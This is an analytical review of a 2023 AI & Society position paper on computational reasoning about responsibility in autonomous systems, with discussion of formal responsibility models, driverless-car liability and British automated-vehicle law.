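# "Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems" by Vahid Yazdanpanah and Colleagues (AI &amp; Society, 2023)

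## What the paper claims and where it came from

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions instead of following step-by-step instructions. Driverless cars are the usual example, but trading software and surgical robots that do parts of an operation by themselves also count. These systems seldom act alone. Computer scientists use the term "multiagent system" when the actions of several agents, human or artificial, together determine what happens. At a road junction with driverless cars, pedestrians and a human driver, for example, it can be hard to say who has to keep the junction safe, and even harder to say who should answer for a crash.

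Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, argue that computers should be able to help answer both questions, and that autonomous systems would be more trustworthy if they could. Their position paper, published in the Open Forum section of *AI & Society*, contains no experiments or theorems. They name open problems, point to existing methods that might help, and propose a research agenda. The journal received the manuscript in June 2021, published it online in December 2022 and included it in the August 2023 issue (volume 38, number 4, pages 1453–1464), so some citations give 2022 and others 2023.

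### Origins and authors

The idea goes back to *Responsibility ascription in trustworthy autonomous systems*, a five-page contribution that Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) wrote for NC State's *Embedding AI in Society Symposium*. The symposium met online on 18 and 19 February 2021, with about 50 presenters from philosophy, law, history, engineering and other fields. The journal article belongs to a special issue of the same name.

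Three months later, six of the seven authors, all but Sarvapali Ramchurn, published a six-page version in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. That version, *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021), already had the journal article's four problems and three research themes. They later added mostly a frame (the link to reliability and legality), longer discussion of each problem, and a comparison with neighbouring research.

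The authors are computer scientists. Vahid Yazdanpanah, Enrico Gerding, Sebastian Stein, Timothy Norman and Ramchurn were at the University of Southampton, Mehdi Dastani was at Utrecht, and Catholijn Jonker was at Delft. Southampton lists Yazdanpanah as a lecturer who works on multiagent systems and the responsibility of AI systems. Jonker is professor of interactive intelligence at TU Delft. Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence, is chief executive of RAi UK, a British responsible-AI organisation, and directs the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub.

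That hub helped pay for the paper through Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which also supported the work with a grant on connected vehicles and a fellowship on "citizen-centric" AI. The Dutch education ministry's Hybrid Intelligence Center and an EU project, Humane AI Net, also provided funding. Some of the paper's vocabulary probably comes from the hub's name. The authors consistently call their goal "trustworthy autonomous systems" and treat the need for trustworthiness as settled.

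### Responsibility before and after the event

The word "responsible" can point forward or backward in time. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* entry, a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drug and the patient for taking it. Here the word describes what each person has to do, before anything has happened. When people call a captain responsible for a shipwreck, they single out one person to answer for a past event that had many causes.

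Yazdanpanah and colleagues base their paper on this distinction. Forward-looking responsibility concerns something still to be done or ensured, as when Alice takes charge of transport for a picnic and Bob takes charge of the food. Backward-looking responsibility concerns something that has already happened. Their example is a crash involving three driverless cars, two pedestrians and a car with a human driver, after which someone has to find out who caused it, who knew how to avoid it and whether anyone arranged it on purpose. The two directions are often linked, because the agent assigned a task is the obvious one to ask when it goes undone, but a passer-by with no task can still cause a crash. Yazdanpanah and colleagues distinguish several forms of responsibility within each direction, but their central argument relies only on the two directions.

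### The argument

Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold that trustworthiness is not a single property. They take this from *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, which two of them wrote with a third colleague. In that earlier paper, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings call a partnership trustworthy by design if its people and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves around each other's strengths and weaknesses, and answer for what they do. Yazdanpanah and colleagues choose two of the possible facets of trustworthiness, reliability and legality.

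Reliability in engineering usually means that a system behaves as its designers intended. The authors want a wider sense that includes the society where the system operates, and much of their discussion is about whether a task still gets done when one part fails. They never define legality outright, but they usefully distinguish whether a class of autonomous systems is legal to use, which a government can declare, from whether a particular car, or one component of it, caused an unlawful act on a particular day. They want tools for answering the second question. They then match reliability with forward-looking responsibility and legality with backward-looking responsibility.

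The authors next discuss guidance from the European Commission's expert group and the British government, which calls for monitoring and control of autonomous systems so that they do not break laws or violate social values. They agree with all of it, but object that an engineer cannot build anything from a statement of how systems ought to behave. They say the gap between principle and practice will remain as long as the discussion stays at the level of such statements.

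To close this gap, they look for a concept that is rich enough to describe people, organisations and norms, and that a computer can work with. They propose responsibility. Courts, employers and friends planning a picnic already use the concept, and logicians and computer scientists have formal models of it. Some of these models are built on networks of causes, and others on what an agent has the power to bring about or avoid.

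The picnic example shows how the two sides fit together. Suppose Alice is a driverless car. Making Alice responsible for transport is a social arrangement, but it is sensible only if the car can do the job, given the state of the roads and whatever the other agents may do. A program can in principle check this before the picnic, so the planners can find out in advance if they have given the task to the wrong agent.

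The claim that responsibility is computable "in principle" was partly a hope. In the conference version, Yazdanpanah and colleagues conceded that one family of methods, which uses cost-sharing techniques to divide responsibility fairly within a group, takes too much computation to scale. They left this out of the journal article. This does not defeat the argument, since other methods may need less computation.

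### How strong is the conclusion?

The abstract makes claims of quite different strength. The modest one, which few people would dispute, is that work on trustworthiness "will benefit from technical advancements in capturing various forms of responsibility". A few lines later, the authors write that responsibility reasoning "should play a key role" at every stage of design, development and deployment, and they call for AI systems themselves to do this reasoning, alongside the people who design, monitor and govern them. Two of the seven authors, Dastani and Yazdanpanah, go further in *Responsibility of AI Systems* (2022), where they call it "essential" to have precise methods for determining who or what is to account for an AI system's behaviour.

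The argument supports the modest claim that responsibility is a suitable concept for achieving reliability and legality. To show that it is necessary, the authors would have to rule out other ways of achieving them, and they don't try. An engineer can add a backup component and test it without any theory of responsibility. A legislature could make the manufacturer pay for every crash, regardless of fault, so that courts would not need to apportion blame. Such alternatives may well be worse (the second would do little to discourage a reckless owner), but the authors don't make the comparison.

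Yazdanpanah and colleagues come closest to arguing that automated reasoning about responsibility is necessary when they discuss the courts. Someone has to assign responsibility after a crash in any case, and they expect driverless traffic to produce more incidents, with more parties to each, than judges can work through by hand. If they are right, courts will need some kind of automated help. They do not estimate how many incidents there would be or how much judicial time each would take.

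The authors organize their argument by problem and never go through the stages one by one, so readers have to piece together the case for "every stage" themselves.

The authors argue that machines should reason about their own responsibility because an agent that only maximises efficiency is unlikely to behave ethically, whereas one that anticipates its responsibility can limit harm. This contrast leaves out a third kind of agent, whose designers simply attach a heavy penalty to harm. A car can avoid pedestrians without having any concept of being responsible for them. The authors' case looks stronger where several agents could each prevent the same harm. A penalty on collisions gives a car no information about how the work of avoiding one is divided among the agents, but a model of responsibility might.

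### The case for human control

A rival answer is that responsibility should always lie with people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at TU Delft, give the most careful version of this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a principle that campaigners proposed in the debate on autonomous weapons: humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The campaigners worried that an armed drone could kill civilians by mistake and nobody would be accountable for the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the principle to driverless cars and other civilian machines.

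Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for this, both of which a system must meet. They don't equate it with having a person "in the loop", because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing that matters.

One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must follow the relevant moral reasons of human beings and the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that it would have behaved differently had those been different. They illustrate the failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

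The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept that it is their business but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one meets the condition, even though everyone means well, because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

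Neither condition requires a person to be steering. A designer who finished work long before an accident can satisfy the tracing condition. A road authority can help satisfy the tracking condition by giving driverless cars their own lanes, so that cars that handle cyclists badly don't encounter any. A highly autonomous machine can therefore be under human control in the relevant sense without reasoning about responsibility itself. If the conditions aren't met, the remedy is to redesign the machine or its surroundings, train the people involved, or restrict the machine's use.

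Yazdanpanah and colleagues reply briefly that people cannot always tell which part of a system they should take over, or when. They conclude that research on responsibility reasoning is "necessary to decide who, and to what extent, is responsible". The observation about people is sound. Ramchurn and colleagues cite crashes of self-driving cars whose drivers were asleep or watching videos, and note that people may lack the time or ability to understand what a machine is about to do.

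But this point doesn't work as an objection to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say much the same thing themselves. They want research into whether drivers are able and motivated to take over when the car alerts them, and new training and licensing if they are not. On their account, a driver who cannot tell when to step in is evidence that human control is lacking, which is a reason to restore it. Yazdanpanah and colleagues came close to that conclusion in the conference version, where they made the same observation and then wrote that designers and engineers are responsible for building systems that people can understand well enough to take over. In the journal article, they replaced this appeal to designers and engineers with one to responsibility reasoning, and they do not explain the change.

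The reply is stronger when no single person understands the whole system. The authors expect future systems to combine agents built and owned by different teams for different purposes, and tracing may then fail for everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can say that nobody should have deployed such a system, but a court hearing a crash case still has to reach a decision, and a method for dividing responsibility by degrees would give it a place to start. The two positions are also less opposed than the exchange suggests, because a tool that worked out who could have prevented what would help a designer check whether tracing holds. The authors also state that they are not arguing for treating an artefact as liable.

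### What the authors leave out

Yazdanpanah and colleagues borrow existing notions of responsibility, without discussing the controversies about them, and offer no new notion or philosophical theory of their own. They refer readers to other work for technical detail. They accept that verifiability, security, safety and functionality are also aspects of trustworthiness, but mostly leave them out, along with the differences between criminal law and tort, the law of compensation for harm. Safety is hard to leave out, though, because most of their examples are crashes.

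Leaving out the philosophy hurts their paper more, because they disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly about what makes someone responsible. Yazdanpanah, Stein and Gerding have since taken a step towards filling that gap with a follow-on project, CCAIS's *Computational Responsibility for Trustworthy Citizen-Centric AI* (2023), in which they set out to develop formal models of responsibility with legal scholars and philosophers.

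## The forms of responsibility it distinguishes

Yazdanpanah and colleagues briefly illustrate each form of responsibility. They take the forms from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who first separated them in 1968, and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who discussed them further in 2011.

Role responsibility, which Hart also calls task responsibility, means being in charge of an assigned task, as Alice is in charge of transport for the picnic. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, whatever one knew or intended. A child who plays with a pistol and kills her father is causally responsible for his death but may not be blameworthy, because she may not know what a pistol can do. Someone is accountable for a task they had and did not carry out. Liability comes from breaking a rule that carries a penalty, such as a speed limit.

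These descriptions are too loose for a programmer to do much with. For more exact ones, the authors refer readers to a companion paper that four of them wrote with three other colleagues for *IEEE Internet Computing*.

### The conditions for each form

There, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, start from the pattern "A is responsible for φ", where A is an agent or a group and φ is an outcome, a task or a norm. A norm is a rule that marks a situation as desirable or undesirable, often with a penalty for violation. They then list what has to be true of A and φ for each form:

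| Form | Ability to ensure or prevent φ | Knowledge | Assigned task | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | yes | – | – | – |
| Blameworthiness | yes | yes | – | – |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Sanctionability | yes | yes | – | yes |

An agent is blameworthy for an outcome if it could have avoided it and knew that it could. It is accountable if it also had the task of bringing something about and failed to, and sanctionable if it is blameworthy for violating a norm. A delivery car that arrives late without breaking any rule can be accountable but not sanctionable, while one that hits a pedestrian can be sanctionable but not accountable, because the rule it broke was not part of its delivery task.

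Causal responsibility is missing from the table. The authors call the "Responsibility" in its top row strategic responsibility, meaning the power to ensure or prevent an outcome whatever the others do. The child with the pistol is responsible in both senses, since she fired it and could have left it alone, but a person can be responsible in one sense and not the other.

### Two cars at a junction

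In the companion paper's main example, a red car and a blue car arrive at a junction. Each can go forward or stop, and they crash if both go forward at once.

Before the cars cross, neither can guarantee that both will do so safely, because neither controls the other. Together they can guarantee it by having one go first and the other follow. So the pair has forward-looking responsibility for safe passage, but neither car has it alone.

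If blue and red crash, each car is individually responsible, because either could have prevented the crash by stopping, whatever the other did. Responsibility fell on the pair in the earlier case because getting both cars across takes both of them.

Blameworthiness also depends on what a car knows. Yazdanpanah and colleagues first suggest that the red car may misjudge the blue car's speed and not realise that going forward means a crash, in which case it is responsible but not necessarily blameworthy. Their formal model is stricter. Neither car can tell whether the other has already crossed, but a car counts as knowingly able to avoid the crash if it has a strategy that works in every situation it cannot tell apart from the real one. Stopping is such a strategy, so both cars are blameworthy. On this definition, ignorance is an excuse only if no cautious option would have worked. That seems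 right for traffic, where a driver who can't judge an oncoming car's speed ought to wait.

The same uncertainty has a consequence that Yazdanpanah and colleagues don't mention. The car that stops can't tell when the other has crossed, so if it must act the same way whenever it observes the same thing, it never sets off. The pair can still avoid a crash, but unless the cars can communicate, it can no longer guarantee that both get across and loses its forward-looking responsibility for safe passage.

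A group's responsibility also depends on how knowledge is spread among its members. They may all know that a plan works and know that the others know it, they may all know it without being sure that the others do, or they may know it only if they pool what each knows. Yazdanpanah and colleagues think it reasonable to blame a group on the basis of pooled knowledge when, for example, one firm made all the cars and they can be expected to share information. Cars from different makers may be unable to understand each other, or may even send false messages.

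Yazdanpanah and colleagues add a green car and two pedestrians, Alice and Bob, to bring in tasks and norms. The green car carries goods and has a delivery deadline. If it could have met the deadline and didn't, it is accountable. But the researchers say that holding an agent to account is justifiable only if the tasks were suitably allocated. Delegating a task doesn't necessarily pass on all the accountability for it. The delegate may be accountable for not doing the task, and the delegator for choosing the wrong agent.

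The norm forbids cars from hitting pedestrians and sets a penalty of $100,000. The green car hits Alice, while the blue car crosses without touching her, but only because green got there first. The authors conclude that blue and green are sanctionable as a group, since together they could have prevented the collision. This follows from the ability condition, because blue would have hit Alice if green had stopped. The result is still odd for blue, which hit nobody, and a traffic court would more likely penalise green alone. The authors do not work out how the two cars would share the penalty.

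### Responsibility as a degree of causation

Yazdanpanah and colleagues point to two ways of making responsibility computable. One comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, and builds on causation. The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have failed to happen without it. In an election won 11–0, no vote passes this test, since changing any one of them makes no difference. Chockler and Halpern therefore count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some other votes had changed. The degree of responsibility is

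1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event in question. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election k is zero, and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. The degrees can therefore add up to more than 1, and nobody should read them as shares of a fixed total.

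Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle and it shatters. Either stone would have been enough, so one throw has to be removed before the other becomes decisive, and each thrower's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Dastani and Yazdanpanah give this result in their survey for stones thrown one after another. But Chockler and Halpern get 1/2 each only in a simple model that does not record which stone arrived first. Once the model includes Suzy's stone hitting first, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and his degree is 0. Suzy's is either 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the modeller considers a case in which Billy's perfectly aimed throw misses. In a crash case, lawyers on opposite sides could dispute such modelling choices before anyone calculated a degree of responsibility.

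Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, defining an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but if each thinks there is a 1/10 chance that he has the live bullets, each has blame 1/10.

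### Responsibility as the power to prevent

The other approach, from Bulling and Dastani's *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, starts from what groups of agents can do. A group is responsible for an outcome if it can prevent the outcome whatever everyone else does, and if every other group that can do so contains it. At most one group can meet this definition, and often none does. Bulling and Dastani therefore add "weak" responsibility, which requires only that the group can prevent the outcome and could no longer do so if any member left.

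Bulling and Dastani's example is close to the two-car junction. Two drivers will crash if both drive. Either driver could prevent the crash by waiting, and a relative of the second driver could prevent it by poisoning that driver first. Each of the three is weakly responsible on their own, and no group is responsible in the strict sense. Bulling and Dastani accept that the relative is weakly responsible, although this looks absurd, and say that their notion has no moral connotation. It also doesn't require the crash to have happened. The red and blue cars are likewise only weakly responsible in these terms, so the companion paper's "responsibility" is the weak kind, applied to an outcome that has occurred.

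*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) added knowledge and a history of events. In its example, four community leaders drop pills into a king's wine. N and E first drop 1 and 3 grams of poison, then W and S drop 3 and 5 grams of an antidote that is itself deadly. Four grams of either substance kills, and a gram of one cancels a gram of the other. After the doses cancel, 4 grams of antidote remain, and the king dies.

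No leader could have saved the king alone, but W and S could have done it together: W drops his pill, S keeps his, and 1 harmless gram of poison remains. N and W could have saved him by keeping their pills, but only if they had known that E would drop hers. If E had kept her pill too, S's 5 grams alone would have been fatal. They did not know, so they are not a responsible group. (A later step in the same paper divides responsibility among individuals with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.)

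In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2026), Karimian, Khan and Lespérance proved that an agent can cause an outcome without being able to prevent it, and can be able to prevent an outcome without causing it. In their counterexample, two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stepped in does nothing. The waiter is a cause of the attempted murder but could not have prevented it, since one of the killers would have served the drink instead. The guard could have prevented it but, under the paper's definition of a cause, did not contribute to it. Only the killers, as a pair, are responsible in both senses. A court might well want to know both whether each party caused the outcome and whether they could have prevented it, which is a reason to keep both kinds of model.

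### The car that could not see

Dastani and Yazdanpanah prefer the approach based on agents' powers. They object that Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility treat a driver's action as a mere event and ignore what the agent knew and wanted and which norms applied.

In their example, a blue car turns right at a junction where a building hides Alice from its view. A red car can see her and could warn blue, but both cars head towards her and blue hits her first. According to Dastani and Yazdanpanah, the causal approach makes each car 1/2 responsible, whether or not blue could have known she was there. They would instead make responsibility depend on whether red warned blue. If red warned blue and both carried on, each is 1/2 responsible, whichever car hits her. If red gave no warning and hit Alice, red alone is responsible. If red gave no warning and blue hit her, they hold that blue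 had no strategy for avoiding the harm, so any responsibility falls on the cars as a group.

Part of this criticism is unfair to Chockler and Halpern. If blue hit Alice before red arrived, their more detailed model would give red a responsibility of 0, as it does Billy. Their definition of blame also accounts for knowledge. It uses what the agent believed before acting, although Dastani and Yazdanpanah say it uses the knowledge of whoever is judging the case. If blue thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a pedestrian behind the building, and its turn would have been decisive if there was one, its blame is 1/10. Chockler and Halpern also allow a court to use what the agent ought to have believed. A doctor unaware of a drug's well-documented side effects has 0 blame based on the doctor's actual beliefs, but a high degree of blame based on the beliefs a lawyer could say the doctor should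 have had.

The rest of the criticism holds, since Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and alternative actions "by design" and accept that moral judgements need both. But Dastani and Yazdanpanah concede that the models they prefer don't yet handle wants and norms either. They ask, but don't answer, whether a car is excused if its maker designed it to put its passengers first, or if a traffic law forbade it to swerve off the road.

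Their verdict on blue is also hard to reconcile with the junction example. Turning left or waiting would have kept blue from hitting anyone who might have been behind the building. In the companion paper, having a cautious option like this made both cars blameworthy. Dastani and Yazdanpanah allow that blue might still be responsible if it could have found out about Alice, for instance by asking red or a sensor on the building.

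### Liability without knowledge

The table makes knowledge a condition of sanctionability, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues write in the journal article that "knowledgeably causing harm is crucial for liability ascription". As a general statement about law, this is wrong. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a guide by computer scientists and lawyers at York, note that strict criminal liability, which is common in regulatory offences, has no mental element. Speeding, which Yazdanpanah and colleagues use as an example of liability, is usually such an offence. Strict product liability doesn't depend on what the maker knew either, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong. Even negligence depends on whether someone breached a duty of care, so a driver who failed to notice a danger can still be liable.

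Yazdanpanah and colleagues set aside the differences between kinds of law. That formally excuses them from dealing with strict liability, but it is a large omission because strict liability is an obvious candidate for handling harm done by machines. Their basic definition, responsibility for violating a norm that carries a penalty, doesn't mention knowledge and would fit strict liability well enough. It would be simpler to take knowledge out of the sanctionability row and let each norm specify what the violator must have known.

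Porter and colleagues also start from Hart, but their list is different: causal, role, legal liability and moral responsibility. They make knowledge a general condition only for moral responsibility. They call someone morally accountable when others may fairly blame or punish them for falling short of a duty, whereas in the companion paper accountability means answering for an undone task. They have no separate category for the power to prevent an outcome, although moral responsibility requires that the person acted voluntarily and without undue pressure.

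Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the NESS test for causation, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The test gives a yes or no answer, whereas Chockler and Halpern assign a degree of responsibility. In the 11–0 election, every vote counts as a cause because it belongs to some set of six votes that was just enough to win. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) compares the test with his own definition of a cause.

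The largest disagreement is about who can be responsible. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks but cannot have legal or moral duties, so it cannot be liable or morally responsible. They warn that talk of shifting moral responsibility onto machines could help people and companies evade their own. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call the cars themselves blameworthy and sanctionable. If Porter and colleagues are right, somebody else has to pay the $100,000 for hitting Alice, and the companion paper's conditions don't determine who.

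## Four unsolved problems in reliability and law

Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply these forms of responsibility to four open problems. The two reliability problems are how to build a system that keeps working when a part fails, and how to keep track of who answers for a task when people and machines share it. The two legal problems are how to divide a group's responsibility among its members, and how to decide who is liable when a machine breaks a rule.

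### Backup

The authors argue that society will not accept driverless cars unless the cars can cope with failures. They support this by citing the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. The Act is now law, but an amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Yazdanpanah and colleagues give the example of a system of three software agents in which only agent A can update a stored value. If A fails, no other agent can correct the problem. If at least two coordinated agents had the task, the system would duplicate some work but survive the loss of one. They therefore propose using degrees of responsibility to measure resilience. A system is more resilient when no agent has full responsibility for a task.

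Chockler and Halpern's formula suits this purpose. When A alone updates the value, its degree of responsibility is 1. When two agents update it and either would have been enough, each has degree 1/2, and with three such agents each has degree 1/3. The denominator is the number of agents that would have to fail for the task to go undone.

The formula also shows a slip in the conference version, where Yazdanpanah and colleagues wrote that a system has redundancy if at least two agents have a non-zero degree of responsibility. If two agents each write half of the value, both have a non-zero degree, but the failure of either ruins the result. Each agent's degree is 1, so this system is correctly classed as fragile under the journal article's wording, which rules out full responsibility.

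The degree doesn't account for how likely failures are. In an invented example, two agents each fail 10% of the time, and either can do the job alone. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If they run the same faulty code and fail on the same inputs, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second agent adds no reliability. Each agent's degree is 1/2 in both cases, so an engineer who relied on degrees alone could add a backup that doesn't make the system more reliable.

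Degrees of responsibility can show that a system depends on a single agent, but an engineer also needs to know how often the agents fail and whether they fail together. Yazdanpanah and colleagues worry that combining agents from different teams makes resilience harder to design. This variety may be an advantage for backup, however, because programs written separately are less likely to share a flaw.

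Agents who share a task are each still responsible if none of them does it. If both agents fail to update the value, either could have prevented the failure by acting, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula.

### Control that changes hands

Accountability is harder to determine when control passes between a person and a machine. The authors take the term "flexible autonomy" from Jennings and colleagues (2014) for systems that sometimes act independently of people and sometimes work under close human guidance. In aviation, where autopilots are mature, the authors think that letting the machine take over from people may make the whole system more resilient, and that it is reasonable for whichever agent knows more about the situation to lead. They then ask who is accountable for the decisions.

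One of their suggestions is co-active design, a method that Jonker helped to develop. It treats the people and machines in a team as dependent on each other, and designers build in four features:

- Team members can monitor what the others are doing.
- They can take over tasks from each other.
- They can inform and direct each other when they see complications coming.
- They know how the others work, so they can predict what the others will do.

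Yazdanpanah and colleagues also suggest formal models of organisations, which could represent delegation and shared control. They expect co-active design to let designers promise users that someone accountable for a failure can be found "at every point of operation".

The four features would help a team work together, but they don't determine who is accountable. Suppose a car is driving itself while the person in it reads. It meets roadworks it can't handle and hands back control two seconds before a collision. In the companion paper, an agent is accountable only for a task that it had and could have done. After the handover, the driver has the task but no time to do it. The car could have braked earlier, but it no longer has the task. Neither would meet the conditions at the moment of the crash, even if each could observe and predict the other perfectly. Accountability could instead be assessed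 at an earlier moment, when the car still had the task, but somebody would have to decide to use that moment.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with this by requiring the car to hand over control safely. If a car must be able to issue a request for a person to take over, the government must set requirements designed to ensure that the car gives the person enough time, drives safely and legally in the meantime, and deals safely with a person who doesn't respond. Until that time runs out, the person generally isn't guilty of an offence for how the car drives. The immunity continues after that if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive person.

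This names someone responsible at almost every point of operation, and it requires little more than a clock and a record of whether the self-driving feature was on. But the details are still missing. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's June consultation on draft safety principles, left safety during the handover to other parts of the rules.

### The poisoned canteen

Yazdanpanah and colleagues use "responsibility void" to mean a situation where a group is clearly responsible but each member's share is unclear. (Several later papers define such gaps differently.) In their example, adapted from a 1925 *Harvard Law Review* article by McLaughlin, one enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert.

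The plain test of causation gives the wrong result here. If the poisoner had not acted, the traveller would still have had an empty canteen, and if the second enemy had not acted, he would have drunk the poison. By this test, neither of them caused his death, although together they plainly killed him.

Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids this result. In the simplest model, where either act is enough to cause death, the death depends on one enemy's act only if the other holds back, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. On Bulling and Dastani's approach, neither enemy could have prevented the death alone, so only the pair is responsible and their individual shares remain open.

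Who caused the traveller's death depends largely on how one describes the outcome. He died of thirst. If the second enemy had left the canteen alone, the traveller would have died of poison instead, so death by thirst depends on the emptying and not on the poisoning. A fuller causal model, which records that the poison never reached him, also makes the second enemy the only cause of the death, much as Suzy's stone is the only cause when it arrives first. The second enemy could reply that the water he poured away could not have kept anyone alive. A court would have to choose between these descriptions before a formula could help.

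Neither measure takes intention into account. The two culprits are "fellow travellers" in the conference version. The journal article calls them enemies to make clear that they meant to do harm, but this changes neither calculation. If the second man had knocked the canteen over by accident, he would still get 1/2 in the simple model. A criminal court would treat an accident very differently from an attempt to kill, and if both men intended to kill, it would hardly halve their guilt because there were two of them. Fractions make more sense in a claim for compensation, where somebody has to divide a sum of money.

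The canteen case is also unusually easy in one respect, because the judge knows everything that happened. The paper's other example is an operation in which surgeons control some tasks and semi-autonomous robots do others by themselves. If the operation fails, who is responsible and to what extent, and would the answer be different if a single surgeon had done everything?

Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out that an act can be safe when someone performs it and still make failure inevitable later. They therefore want tools that keep a history of events, and they suggest basing degrees of responsibility on which agent controlled which resources at what time. Dastani and Yazdanpanah add, following the philosophers Braham and van Hees, that a method for dividing responsibility must also account for what the agents knew and which norms applied.

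An invented case suggests that knowing who controlled which resources won't be enough to assign responsibility. A robot seals one of two blood vessels that feed a piece of tissue, which does no harm while the other stays open. An hour later the surgeon seals the other, and the tissue dies. Each had full control during their own step, so a record of control doesn't show which of them is more responsible. It matters much more whether the surgeon knew that the first vessel was already closed, and whether the robot was supposed to report it.

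### Crash logs as evidence

Yazdanpanah and colleagues write that in ordinary traffic law, the driver who controls a vehicle is liable for an accident it causes. A judge might try to hold the owner of a driverless car liable in the same way under the Latin maxim *qui facit per alium, facit per se*, which means that whoever acts through another does the act himself. They argue that the maxim is no longer enough to decide who is liable, because the car isn't following direct instructions. A judge would also have to consider the makers of its key parts, the designers of its decision-making software and the bodies that run the roads.

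The conclusion seems right, but the lack of direct instructions doesn't establish it. Employers can be liable for what their employees do even when the employees use their own judgement. A better reason is that the owner of a driverless car usually can't inspect or correct its software, while the manufacturer can.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues are also unclear about the car's share of liability. They would give some to every autonomous agent involved in a failure, yet they deny that they want artefacts to be liable. Presumably the people and companies behind the car would take over its share, but they don't explain how. They want sanctions that steer the behaviour of artificial agents, though in the conference version they accepted that imprisonment is meaningless for a machine. A penalty that a car's software takes into account may make it drive more carefully, but it doesn't compensate anyone.

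Their practical proposal is software to analyse the evidence after a crash between autonomous vehicles, which will mainly be log files in the vehicles and in the cloud. The software would apply a formal model of responsibility, based on the theory the legal authorities use, to work out who is sanctionable and to what extent. Since recording every action and message would be wasteful, they would also use the model beforehand to identify the minimum that vehicles need to record. They say that they don't want to automate the judiciary fully and that the software should support human decisions. Dastani and Yazdanpanah likewise leave the decision to the courts.

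The minimum record depends on the theory of responsibility, but manufacturers have to decide what to record before any crash. A log of positions and speeds might be enough to establish which car hit Alice, but it wouldn't show whether the red car had warned the blue one about her, and Dastani and Yazdanpanah's verdict depends on that. If a court later adopts a theory that gives more weight to knowledge, the data it needs may not exist.

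"Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems" justifies automation by the number of incidents that courts would otherwise have to judge by hand. Recent evidence makes this less certain. The UK government cites research, based on data from the American robotaxi company Waymo, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population over 25.3 million miles. At those rates, driverless cars would have to travel eight to twelve times as far to produce as many claims. These figures cover one company in American cities, and the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that such results will necessarily carry over to London's roads. Even if they do, each case may involve more parties and take longer, so the courts' workload could still be a problem,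 though a smaller one.

### Liability fixed in advance

Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider only laws that declare autonomous systems legal or illegal. A legislature can also decide in advance who is liable, in which case a court may not need to identify the part that caused an unlawful act.

Britain has chosen this route. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers pay other road users' claims under an act from 2018. Under the 2024 Act, every car that the government authorises to drive itself must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. A public register names the company. If a journey needs no person ready to take control, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems.

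The immunity from driving offences described earlier applies to a person who is in a position to take control but isn't driving. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a person who has tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. The government can withdraw a car's authorisation because the car has committed a traffic infraction, without first showing that anyone knew it would. The companion paper's definition of sanctionability requires knowledge, so the Act allows a penalty that that definition would not.

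This arrangement needs much less data than the paper's proposal. In a 2025 government statement to Parliament, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, Lightwood said that insurers will need timestamped data showing whether the self-driving system was active. Regulators can demand more, and a company that gives them false safety information commits a crime.

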